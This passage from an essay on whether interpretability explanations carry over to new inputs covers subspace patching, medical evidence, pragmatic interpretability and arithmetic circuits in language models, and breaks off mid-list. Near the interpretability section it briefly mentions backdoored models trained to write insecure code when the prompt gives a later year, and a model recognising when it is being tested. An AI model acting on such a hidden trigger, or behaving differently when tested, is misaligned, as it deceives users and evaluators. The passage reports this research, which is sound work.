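Roughly, the proof works because the activations still contain the whole input. A powerful enough map can recover that input, compute the algorithm's answer, and write back activations that make the network give that answer. The map has then done the computation that the researcher credits to the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

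They also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. The task was to pick the right name, as in the "John and Mary" sentence, and the algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using a small reversible neural network as the map. The interchange score was perfect at every size even for models with random weights, which can't do the task at all.

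Stronger maps also changed conclusions about where variables are in a network. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps scored much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the variables are easier to find in those earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer.

Linear maps gave better evidence. On the 410-million-parameter model, their score rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task and approached 100% only at the end of training, as one would hope from a method that detects something the model learned. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may also be learning part of the task themselves.

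### The dispute over subspace patching

A linear map can mislead in another way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that patching a direction in activation space can change the output as expected even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. Their example network copies its input x. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit doesn't affect the output, and the second is always zero.

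Here is what happens when we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5:

| What we patch | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction in which the first two units rise together | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along the direction in the last row works as well as patching the third unit, which actually carries the signal. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero. Patching along their sum uses the first unit's variation to push the second away from zero.

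Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the "John and Mary" task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in one of the model's feed-forward layers (layers that process each word position separately) that seemed to encode the order of the names. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by 46.7%. About three quarters of the directions in that layer have no effect on anything later in the model. When they removed the part of their direction that lay among those, patching the remainder reduced the preference by only 13.5%. Patching the entire layer raised the preference by 8%.

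Makelov and colleagues also report a success, in which a direction in the model's main stream of activations, which every layer reads from and adds to, had about the same effect after they removed the part that the relevant attention heads can't read. They therefore object only to inferring a real variable from a successful patch, not to the method itself.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the method, which several of them had helped develop. They apply the same removal test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Part of that unit's direction lies among combinations of units that cancel out in the output. If you remove this part and patch 5 into 1 again, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect survives, so by this test the good direction would count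 as an illusion too.

They also object to the metric, the percentage reduction in the model's preference, because it can look large when nothing important has changed. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the preference has fallen by about half, but the model still gives the same answer. The patch in GPT-2's feed-forward layer changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they read as a failure to find anything.

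Wu and colleagues are right about the toy network, where Makelov and colleagues themselves call the division of roles artificial because rotating the coordinates swaps them. But the GPT-2 result doesn't depend on that division. Patching the whole layer didn't help, which suggests the layer wasn't carrying the order of the names on these prompts. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so a successful patch there is little evidence of anything the model learned.

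Both papers study a model from 2019. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues treated the exchange as a disagreement about what explanations are for, since a direction that isn't part of the model's normal computation may still be useful for controlling it.

### States that no input produces

Every input to the toy copying network produces hidden values of the form (x, 0, x). The patched state (3, 2, 1) doesn't have that form, so no input can produce it. In GPT-2, the same sort of patch made the feed-forward layer distinguish strongly between the two name orders, which it barely does normally. Critics worry that such patches show how a broken network behaves rather than how the network behaves on text.

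Avoiding all unnatural states would be too strict. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either, yet this patch correctly shows where the signal travels. Patching all three units gives the natural state (5, 0, 5), but that is the same as running the network on 5, so we learn nothing about the parts. Swaps are informative because they create new combinations, and the network would often never reach those combinations by itself.

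A dormant part of a network matters for predictions about new inputs only if some input can activate it. In the copying network none can, because the second unit is zero for every x. In the network y = x1 + 5·relu(x1 − x2 − 2), the second unit is also zero on the observed inputs, but the input (5, 1) activates it. A patch that activates a dormant part may therefore have found a real danger or a pathway that will never matter. To find out which, someone has to find an input that produces the same state or show that none exists.

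### Replies

Defenders can accept much of this and still argue that explanations hold beyond their data, for example by restricting the maps. Sutter and colleagues themselves suggest using linear maps where there is reason to believe a network encodes the relevant features linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a nonlinear causal variable in a large pretrained language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use nonlinear encodings. This supports the restriction only weakly, because most studies search only with linear maps.

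Another reply is to add new kinds of intervention, which can rule out some of the surviving hypotheses, as the larger patch did in the ReLU network. The data must also contain the right variation. Joshi and colleagues describe a type of sparse autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts and can provably recover a concept if the pairs vary it suitably. If sentiment and topic always change together, the autoencoder can't separate them, and more pairs of the same kind won't help.

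The most useful reply for forecasting is probably to test explanations on held-out conditions. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on others, it scored low, which showed that the map was a fit to its training names. Wu and colleagues similarly criticise a second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on factual recall, because it fitted a direction to a single pair of facts. They ask for many training examples and separate test examples. But held-out tests can miss problems, since Makelov and colleagues had tested their direction for name order on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and it still had its 46.7% effect.

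Researchers can also state the range of their claims. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most circuit analyses study one model, often at a single point in its training, so it is typically unknown whether a circuit exists in a larger version or one trained from a different random seed. A claim limited to a specific model, prompts and interventions is easier to defend, but it does not cover anything else, including the inputs a forecaster cares about.

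Some researchers would stop looking for the true mechanism and judge methods by whether they succeed on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the task but fail at the real goal. Their example is probes built on sparse autoencoders, which failed under distribution shift in a 2025 study. They list as an open research question whether Pearl and Bareinboim's conditions for carrying a result from one population to another could predict which prompts an edit will affect before anyone edits the model.

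## The case for trusting outcome tests over mechanisms: lessons from medicine

Critics of circuits doubt that researchers have found the right mechanism. Another worry, familiar from medicine, is that doctors can be right about a mechanism, as far as they have traced it, and still be wrong about what happens to the patient. Many such mistakes are on record because doctors have spent decades checking predictions from mechanisms against results.

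### Why doctors rank mechanisms low

In *Evidence-Based Medicine* (1992), the Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group called knowledge of disease mechanisms necessary but insufficient for deciding on treatment, because a treatment that follows logically from physiology may not work. The group wanted doctors to consult clinical research, above all randomised trials. Much of medicine had until then assumed that a doctor who understood a disease well enough could work out how to treat it.

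In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a treatment or a comparison, often a placebo (a dummy treatment). This comes close to meeting Woodward's conditions for an intervention. Random assignment has no systematic connection with the patients' other characteristics, and if nobody knows who got the placebo, people's hopes for the treatment can't explain a difference between the groups. Doctors learn from the result whether the treatment changed the outcome, but not how.

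The group acknowledged that it had no long-term trial showing that doctors trained in its methods had healthier patients. It had only a rationale for its proposal, and it warned that "compelling rationale has often proved misleading".

Other organisations turned this view into rankings, usually called evidence hierarchies. According to CEBM (2016), Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine first produced its levels of evidence in 1998. For the question of whether a treatment helps, the 2011 version has five levels:

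1. Systematic reviews of randomised trials, or n-of-1 trials, in which one patient alternates between treatment and control in random order.
2. Single randomised trials, or observational studies with dramatic effects.
3. Controlled studies that follow groups of patients without randomising them.
4. Case series, case-control studies and comparisons with past patients.
5. Reasoning from mechanisms.

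*The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence* (OCEBM Levels of Evidence Working Group, 2011) allows doctors to move a study down the ranking if it is poorly done or doesn't match their question, and up if its effect is large. *Evidence in Medicine and Evidence-Based Medicine* (Worrall, 2007) raises difficulties with the reasons given for such rankings and with the special place of randomised trials.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

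Some people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. These people are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, set out the reasoning for prescribing them:

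1. The patient swallows the drug, which passes through the stomach and bloodstream to the heart.
2. The drug changes the electrical behaviour of the heart's cells, and the extra beats become less frequent.
3. With fewer extra beats, fewer patients die suddenly.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the last step. Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, describes a double-blind trial that began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres, with 4,400 patients planned. The patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none.

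Before randomising anyone, the investigators gave the patients the drugs openly and checked the effect with a portable heart monitor. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) records that 2,309 patients had entered this phase by the end of March 1989. One of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, or 75%. The investigators randomly assigned only these patients to the drug or a placebo. The design therefore favoured the mechanism, since steps 1 and 2 had already worked in everyone they compared.

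Researchers in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide in April 1989, after an average follow-up of ten months, because patients on the drugs were dying more often than patients on placebo.

| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, 1989 report | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
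| All deaths, 1989 report | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia, final count | 43 of 755 (5.7%) | 16 of 743 (2.2%) |
| All deaths, final count | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final totals for all deaths. The investigators continued to test moricizine until August 1991, when they also stopped that part early because of excess deaths.

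Step 3 failed, and it could have failed in two ways. The extra beats might be like the barometer reading, a sign of a damaged heart but not a cause of death. Or suppressing them might prevent some deaths while the drugs cause more in another way. We can't tell which happened from the totals. If suppression did nothing, the drugs caused fatal arrhythmias in about 3.5% of patients, the difference between the groups. If suppression prevented every arrhythmic death that would have happened without the drugs, the drugs caused all the arrhythmic deaths in the treated group, 5.7% of patients. In either case, the drugs had an effect that the three-step chain left out.

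In 1991 the investigators still described the cause of the excess deaths as unknown. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) gives the explanation that cardiologists now favour. Flecainide slows the spread of electrical signals through the heart. In muscle that is short of blood, the signals already travel unevenly, and slowing them further can let a signal loop back and set off a dangerous rhythm. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* reports supporting evidence from dogs. Flecainide reached half its maximum effect in provoking arrhythmias at 0.75 micromoles per litre when the heart was acutely short of blood, and at 17 when the damage had healed. The usual range in patients is 0.5 to 1.7, so an ordinary dose could be dangerous in a heart that is acutely short of blood and fairly safe in one that has healed.

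Mechanistic reasoning had missed the harm, and so had plenty of outcome data. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, a 1990 article on the interim results, notes that drug companies already had records of more than 3,000 patients on the two drugs, and it found no indication of such serious harm in those records. Without a comparison group, a few deaths among heart patients probably looked like the disease taking its course, and it took a controlled comparison to reveal the problem.

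In *When I use a word . . . Mechanisms and evidence*, Aronson (2016) recalls Benjamin Spock's advice that babies should sleep on their fronts, because a baby lying on its back might vomit, inhale the vomit and die. Parents followed this advice until studies showed that babies should sleep on their backs. Spock had identified one way that sleeping position might kill a baby, but his reasoning didn't allow for others.

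The other case is St John's wort, a herbal remedy. In laboratory tests, it increases the activity of enzymes that help break down about half of known drugs, including many steroids, so one would expect it to lower steroid levels in people who take it. But Howick and colleagues cite a clinical study in which the levels of one group of steroids didn't fall, presumably because something else in the body compensated.

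### When a chain of mechanisms counts as evidence

Reasoning from mechanisms can still be useful despite these cases. *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2010) compares it with trials, which also vary in quality. Doctors trust a trial less if it is too small or if patients know which treatment they are getting. The paper proposes two standards for judging mechanistic reasoning. The chain from the treatment to the outcome must be "not incomplete", and the reasoning must account for complexity, such as other effects of the treatment that might offset the intended one. Reasoning that meets both standards can and should count as evidence that a treatment works.

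The reasoning about extra heartbeats met neither condition. Doctors knew that extra beats and sudden deaths go together, but at step 3 they had no evidence that suppressing the beats would prevent the deaths. The reasoning also did not account for the drugs' other effects on the heart. The awkward phrase "not incomplete" is probably deliberate, since one can sometimes point to a missing link but can rarely prove that none is missing.

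Howick and colleagues count stroke treatment as a sound use of mechanisms. Some strokes happen because an artery in the brain bursts, and others because something blocks one. Aspirin helps patients with a blocked artery but may harm those with a burst one, and a CT scan can distinguish the two kinds of stroke. Trials show what aspirin does in each group, and doctors use the mechanism to identify which group a patient belongs to.

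Some philosophers give mechanisms a larger role. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued for a view now known as the Russo-Williamson thesis. *Evaluating the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee’s position* quotes it: "To establish causal claims, scientists need the mutual support of mechanisms and dependencies". A dependency is a difference in the outcome when the supposed cause is present, which is what a trial measures. On this view, a few positive trials wouldn't establish that a homeopathic remedy works, because nobody has a credible account of how it could work.

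Howick objects in *Exposing the Vanities-and a Qualified Defense-of Mechanistic Reasoning* (2011) that scientists don't need mechanistic reasoning when they have high-quality controlled studies. The arrhythmia trial seems to support him. Doctors rightly stopped prescribing the drugs to patients like those in the trial because of the death counts, although nobody could yet say how the drugs were killing people. A defender of the thesis could answer that it requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. That answer rescues the thesis but makes it much weaker, since a good trial is itself evidence that something connects the drug to the deaths.

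Supporters of mechanistic evidence have also replied to the charge that mechanisms mislead. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* describes their view that such evidence can support a claim that a treatment works when doctors combine it with clinical comparisons. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (2026) discusses the worry that including mechanistic studies makes reviews more prone to bias.

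Howick's argument is stronger for claims about the patients in a trial. But Russo and Williamson also argued that a plausible mechanism is likely to operate in many individuals, which would make a causal relation stable across populations. This argument concerns patients outside the trial, about whom trials provide the weakest evidence.

### When a trial result doesn't carry over

The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65. When doctors began prescribing it routinely, it killed a significant number of elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail elderly people have reduced liver function, so the drug behaved differently in their bodies. Howick and colleagues, who take the case from Worrall, say that doctors should have suspected this from what is known about ageing.

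That judgement comes with hindsight, and applying the same reasoning to every new drug would presumably raise many false alarms. Still, knowledge of the liver could have revealed a danger that no count of outcomes among younger adults could. The Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group pointed out in 1992 that most patients would not have qualified for the relevant trial, for example because they are too old or too ill, and that doctors need to understand physiology to judge whether the result applies to these patients.

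A trial's overall result can also mislead about some of the patients in it. In a European trial of surgery on the carotid arteries in the neck, the operation appeared to raise mortality by about 0.5%. But Peter Rothwell found that it benefited the patients whose arteries were severely narrowed.

The arrhythmia trial's results also have a limited range. The *Preliminary report* warned that nobody knew whether they applied to other patients, but Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors have extended them to most forms of structural heart disease. More than three quarters of the trial's patients had enrolled within 30 days of a heart attack, and only about a fifth had a heart that pumped normally. Later studies suggest that flecainide may be fairly safe in some patients with stable disease, but most are observational, and the review calls them too weak to change practice. That caution is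 sensible, given what the company records missed.

Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, has a method for using mechanisms to decide when a result carries over. He starts from a problem he calls the extrapolator's circle. Suppose researchers know that a chemical causes cancer in rats and want to know whether it also does in humans. They could extrapolate if the mechanism were the same in both species. But if they already knew the whole mechanism in humans, they wouldn't need the rat results.

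His answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the mechanism step by step in the animal, then compare only the stages where the two species are most likely to differ. They can often focus on late stages, since an early difference matters only if it leads to a later one.

Steel's example is aflatoxin B1, a poison that affects rats and mice very differently. Rats, mice and humans all first metabolise it into the same substance. Mice then detoxify that substance very effectively, but rats and humans don't. In rat liver cells the substance binds to DNA, and the cells mutate unusually often. Steel concludes that rats are a better guide to humans than mice are.

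Howick and colleagues reply that this is still circular, because researchers learned that the stages were similar by studying humans, which made the animal studies redundant. They also ask how anyone can know that a late stage is a bottleneck, with no route around it.

The first objection seems too strong. The human evidence on the second stage came from laboratory tests of blood samples and involved no clinical outcomes. Neither blood samples nor rat studies alone show that a chemical causes cancer in humans, but together they make a reasonable case. The second objection is harder to answer, because the drugs in the arrhythmia trial did harm by a route that nobody had listed.

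### How far the analogy extends to networks

A network is much easier to study than a patient, because researchers can read, copy and rerun it with little effort and without hurting anybody. They can also change one part of it while holding another at its normal value. Cardiologists couldn't do the equivalent, which was to give a patient flecainide while restoring the extra beats, to see whether the beats mattered. Gaps like the one at step 3 are therefore much easier to find and test in a network.

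However, interventions that are easy to run don't reveal which links are missing. The toy network's second unit, which no observed input switches on, is like the liver in elderly patients, which made no difference until those patients took the drug. Self-repair in language models resembles the compensation that Howick and colleagues suspect in the St John's wort study.

Bottlenecks are easier to establish in neural networks. By design, anything in the prompt that affects a standard language model's output has to pass through the full set of activations between one layer and the next. But that set contains hundreds or thousands of numbers for every word, and an explanation that names a few of them is open to the same doubt as Steel's bottlenecks.

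The extrapolator's circle applies especially strongly to networks, because anyone who has a new input can run the network on it. Tracing the mechanism adds something when the output doesn't settle the question, for instance when nobody knows whether the answer is correct. It can also help researchers who don't yet have the input work out what kind to look for.

Outcome tests are also cheaper for networks than for medical treatments. Trials on patients are slow, expensive and sometimes unethical, so doctors often have to rely on mechanisms. Developers can run a network on millions of prompts and randomise every comparison. If they want to know how it behaves on the kinds of prompts they already have, testing it directly is nearly always better than reasoning from a circuit. The case for mechanisms in networks therefore depends mostly on inputs that nobody has collected or can easily imitate.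 Medicine also still relies on mechanisms in cases like these.

### The turn to measurable tasks

In late 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved towards medicine's preference for outcome tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to work it could check on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a larger goal such as making a model safe. The team recommends trying simple methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail.

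Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explained his team's pivot with an example from Anthropic. Researchers there had studied evaluation awareness, a model's tendency to recognise that it is being tested, in a Claude Sonnet model. Simple steering, which pushes the activations in a chosen direction, worked better than more complex methods. Nanda's team still works with internals, which steering changes directly, but it now requires a method to improve a measurable result.

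The arrhythmia trial gives good reason to trust outcome tests over mechanisms. The drugs reduced the number of extra beats per hour, but patients died. That number was a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that doctors use in place of the outcome they care about. Interpretability also uses surrogates, such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, or how well a written description of a feature predicts when it will be active. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which descriptions scored well even on random structure.

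But a proxy task is also a surrogate, which is in effect Joshi and colleagues' objection. They point to edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone paraphrased the question, and to steering directions that were badly calibrated off-distribution. They propose instead to state the assumptions under which a method recovers the right internal variable. Developers could then check those assumptions before releasing a model, and would know what sort of failure to expect if one were false.

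Medicine gives some reason to doubt that alternative. The doctors who prescribed encainide could have written down their assumption that suppressing extra beats prevents deaths, but they still needed a trial to discover that it was false. Stating assumptions helps most when researchers use them to decide which outcome to test, and Joshi and colleagues do want their conditions to guide testing.

The pragmatists can meet part of the objection by choosing better tasks. Doctors sometimes run pragmatic trials, which exclude few patients and closely imitate ordinary practice, and a proxy task could similarly include many kinds of off-distribution input. Howick and colleagues point out that even a very inclusive trial will probably leave some people out. They suggest, among other things, introducing a promising treatment slowly and modifying it according to what doctors observe. Developers can release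 a model in the same way, which is good for catching common failures. It would do much less to catch the models that Hubinger and colleagues trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave a later year, because every early user would have seen secure code.

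## Whether networks compute by one algorithm or many narrow rules

How far an explanation extends to new inputs depends partly on the kind of computation it describes. If a network adds numbers by one general procedure, someone who knows the procedure can expect correct sums wherever the network represents both numbers properly, including sums nobody has tried. But the network may instead use a bag of heuristics, meaning many narrow rules, each active on some inputs, whose combined effects give the answer. A correct answer to 36 + 59 is then weak evidence that the network will get 212 + 177 right, because other rules would have to produce the second answer, and some sums may have no good rule at all.

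Most of the work on this question uses arithmetic, where anyone can check the answers and researchers know several procedures that would produce them.

### Addition on a circle

The best evidence for a single algorithm comes from modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. A clock does this with p = 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for p = 113. It soon memorised these but got the other pairs wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

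The team then worked out what the trained network computes:

1. It turns each number a into angles of the form 2πka/p, for a few whole numbers k, and stores the sine and cosine of each angle.
2. It combines these with the trigonometric identities for sums, which gives the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score and outputs the answer with the highest one:

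score(c) = Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. All the terms reach this maximum together when c is the right answer.

The network needs several values of k because a single value barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. It used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For an answer that is wrong by 8, k = 14 gives an angle of 112/113 of a turn, so the cosine is 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's cosine of 1. The other four cosines are about −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five count equally, the wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

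This formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the error on unseen pairs fell. Removing the five key frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved performance slightly.

Barez and colleagues describe how measures based on the mechanism rise gradually while accuracy on unseen pairs is still flat, so the algorithm was forming long before accuracy improved. Researchers needed the finished mechanism to define these measures, and then applied them to earlier stages of training. A related account, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one, predicted two effects that experiments then confirmed. One is "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising.

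But these results cover new stages of training and new pairs from the same small set, and they show little about new kinds of input. With p fixed at 113 there are only 12,769 inputs, and each number is a separate symbol, so the network cannot be given the number 113. A table listing every answer would give the same outputs as the algorithm. The algorithm explains why training on 30% of the pairs was enough for the network to get the rest right, but there is no off-distribution input on which to test it.

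### Clock and Pizza

Similar networks may not learn the same algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks with p = 59. They called the procedure above the Clock, and found that a network with a simplified attention step used another one, which they called the Pizza. Instead of adding the two angles, it averages the two points on the circle and works out the answer from where the midpoint lies. Its scores have an extra factor:

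score(c) = Σ_k |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor is small when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. But the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. A network that only had this circle could not distinguish the two pairs.

In practice the network has several circles, and pairs that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong for certain differences between a and b. With three circles, the Pizza network was 91.4% accurate and the Clock network was 100% accurate. Both networks do the task well when intact, but someone who knew which algorithm each one used could therefore have predicted which sums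 would fail first if it were damaged.

One step of the Pizza explanation was itself a behavioural fit. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues listed one layer's outputs for every possible input to establish that it doubles the angle of the midpoint. The paper tries to explain how the layer doubles the angle. Listing all the outputs is a perfectly good check when there are 3,481 inputs, but it would not work for a language model.

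In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets you identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. In the networks, a neuron is active for a group of answers that lie close together on one circle, and the right answer is where many such groups overlap. The theory predicts that the number of circles grows only with the logarithm of p, and the paper confirms this for several kinds of network.

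In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, an overlapping team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined whole groups of neurons together in trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both the Clock and Pizza networks, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the same flat disc, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variance. The team concludes that the Clock representation is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

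This is probably best seen as a dispute about the level of description. The two networks may well share a general method, but Zhong and colleagues found that the score of the right answer depends heavily on a − b in one and much less in the other. Predicting which sums are fragile requires that detail. As in the XOR experiments, more than one description fits the same network.

The proposed common algorithm also resembles a bag of heuristics, since it consists of many neurons that each raise the scores of a group of answers. It counts as an algorithm because the groups are arranged so that their overlaps give the right answer for every input. Prediction depends on whether the rules cover all inputs in this systematic way.

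### A bag of heuristics in language models

Language models learn arithmetic only as a by-product of learning to continue text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models that are weak by current standards: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =", with both numbers between 0 and 300 and an answer that fits in a single token (the unit of text a model reads and writes).

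The researchers used activation patching to find the circuit. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the final position, and the 16 feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. With every other part fixed at its average activation, the circuit had a faithfulness of 96%. The researchers then patched single neurons and found that about 200 in each of these layers were enough, or about 3,200 for each operation.

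They plotted the sums that activated each neuron and found patterns that people can recognise:

- The answer, or one of the two numbers, lies in a certain range, such as 150 to 180.
- It leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 when divided by 5.
- It has certain digits, such as a 6 in the tens place.
- The two numbers are equal.
- In division, the answer is one of two to four particular values.

Rules like these can together identify an answer even though each one fits many answers. For 226 − 68, suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours even answers, and a third favours answers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit all three. If a fourth rule favours answers with a 5 in the tens place, only 158 fits all four.

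To classify the neurons automatically, the researchers compared the list of sums that a rule should cover with an equally long list of the sums to which the neuron contributed most. If the lists overlapped by at least 60%, they counted the neuron as following the rule. This classified 91% of the important neurons. The researchers could not identify a pattern by eye in the other 9%, nearly 300 neurons for each operation, although these neurons also affect the answers.

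The 91% figure probably overstates how tidy the rules are. A neuron can count as following a rule even when two fifths of the sums that activate it most strongly fall outside that rule, and the researchers wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the heuristics by what people can recognise, and that a less biased method might find others.

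The ablation experiments are better evidence that the rules matter. In the first, the researchers set all the neurons of one rule to zero and tested 100 sums that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't, all of which the model had got right. Accuracy on the covered sums fell by 29% on average, from 95%, a larger drop than on the others. It did not fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer and partly because neurons often failed to respond to sums that their rule should cover.

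In the second experiment, the researchers used only the numbers in a sum to work out which rules should apply, then removed neurons belonging to those rules. This damaged accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply. The classification therefore predicted which neurons particular sums depend on, though only for sums in the range the researchers had used to classify the neurons.

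Nikankin and colleagues tested whether a network starts with heuristics and later replaces them with an algorithm, as the grokking networks replaced memorised answers. They studied Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies saved during training. The heuristics built up gradually from the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, at 23,000 training steps, to the last, at 143,000. At every stage, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, so there was no sign of another mechanism. Longer training might still replace the heuristics with an algorithm.

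### Trigonometry in language models

The following year, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) described an algorithm for addition in two of the same models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, they studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix. One coordinate grows with the number's size, and the others place it on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, for example, 36 and 46 are at the same point.

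In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two helices to the final position, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn that into an answer. The researchers tested this by patching, which meant taking a prompt with the wrong first number and replacing that number's activations with the helix formula for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 6.13 for a standard statistical compression with the same number of dimensions. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no such effect.

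This result has two limits. First, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the core step of the algorithm, which combines two helices into the helix for their sum. They suspect that the models use the same identities as the modular addition network, and add that the Clock might be one of several methods. Second, the helix did worse than the statistical compression on three of the five other tasks they tried, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5.

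The range of numbers matters too. The largest single pattern in GPT-J's representations of numbers jumps sharply at 100, which the researchers take to mean that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. They fitted the helix to numbers up to 99, because they had limited their sums to that range so that every answer would be a single token in all three models. The accuracies in the two studies are consistent with a change at 100:

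| Model | Addition, numbers 0–99 (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | Addition, numbers 0–300 (Nikankin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 80.5% | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 77.2% | 30% |
| Llama 8B (version 3.1, then version 3) | 98.0% | 97% |

The comparison is rough, because Kantamneni and Tegmark added instructions to their prompts, which helped considerably. Still, someone who found the Clock in GPT-J on small numbers and expected it to work equally well up to 300 would probably have been badly wrong. An algorithm can fail outside a certain range of inputs, just as a narrow rule can.

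The helix and the bag of heuristics may describe the same neurons. A neuron that reads the circle of ten will be most active for answers with a certain last digit, and a classifier looking for heuristics would label it a remainder or digit rule. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) similarly suggests that many heuristic neurons are fragments of circuits that each handle one digit position. A neuron for answers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 may be tracking the units digit, and one for answers from 200 to 290 may be tracking the hundreds. The paper bases this on a small exploratory study and calls the results preliminary. Nikankin and colleagues instead considered earlier trigonometric findings only part of a more complex mechanism.

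### 36 + 59 by two paths

Anthropic's researchers found a mixture of general and narrow steps in a commercial model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the circuits that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for several tasks, one of which was 36 + 59. The model works out the answer along two parallel paths:

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. It combines rough values, such as "about 40 plus about 60", and ends up with something like 92.
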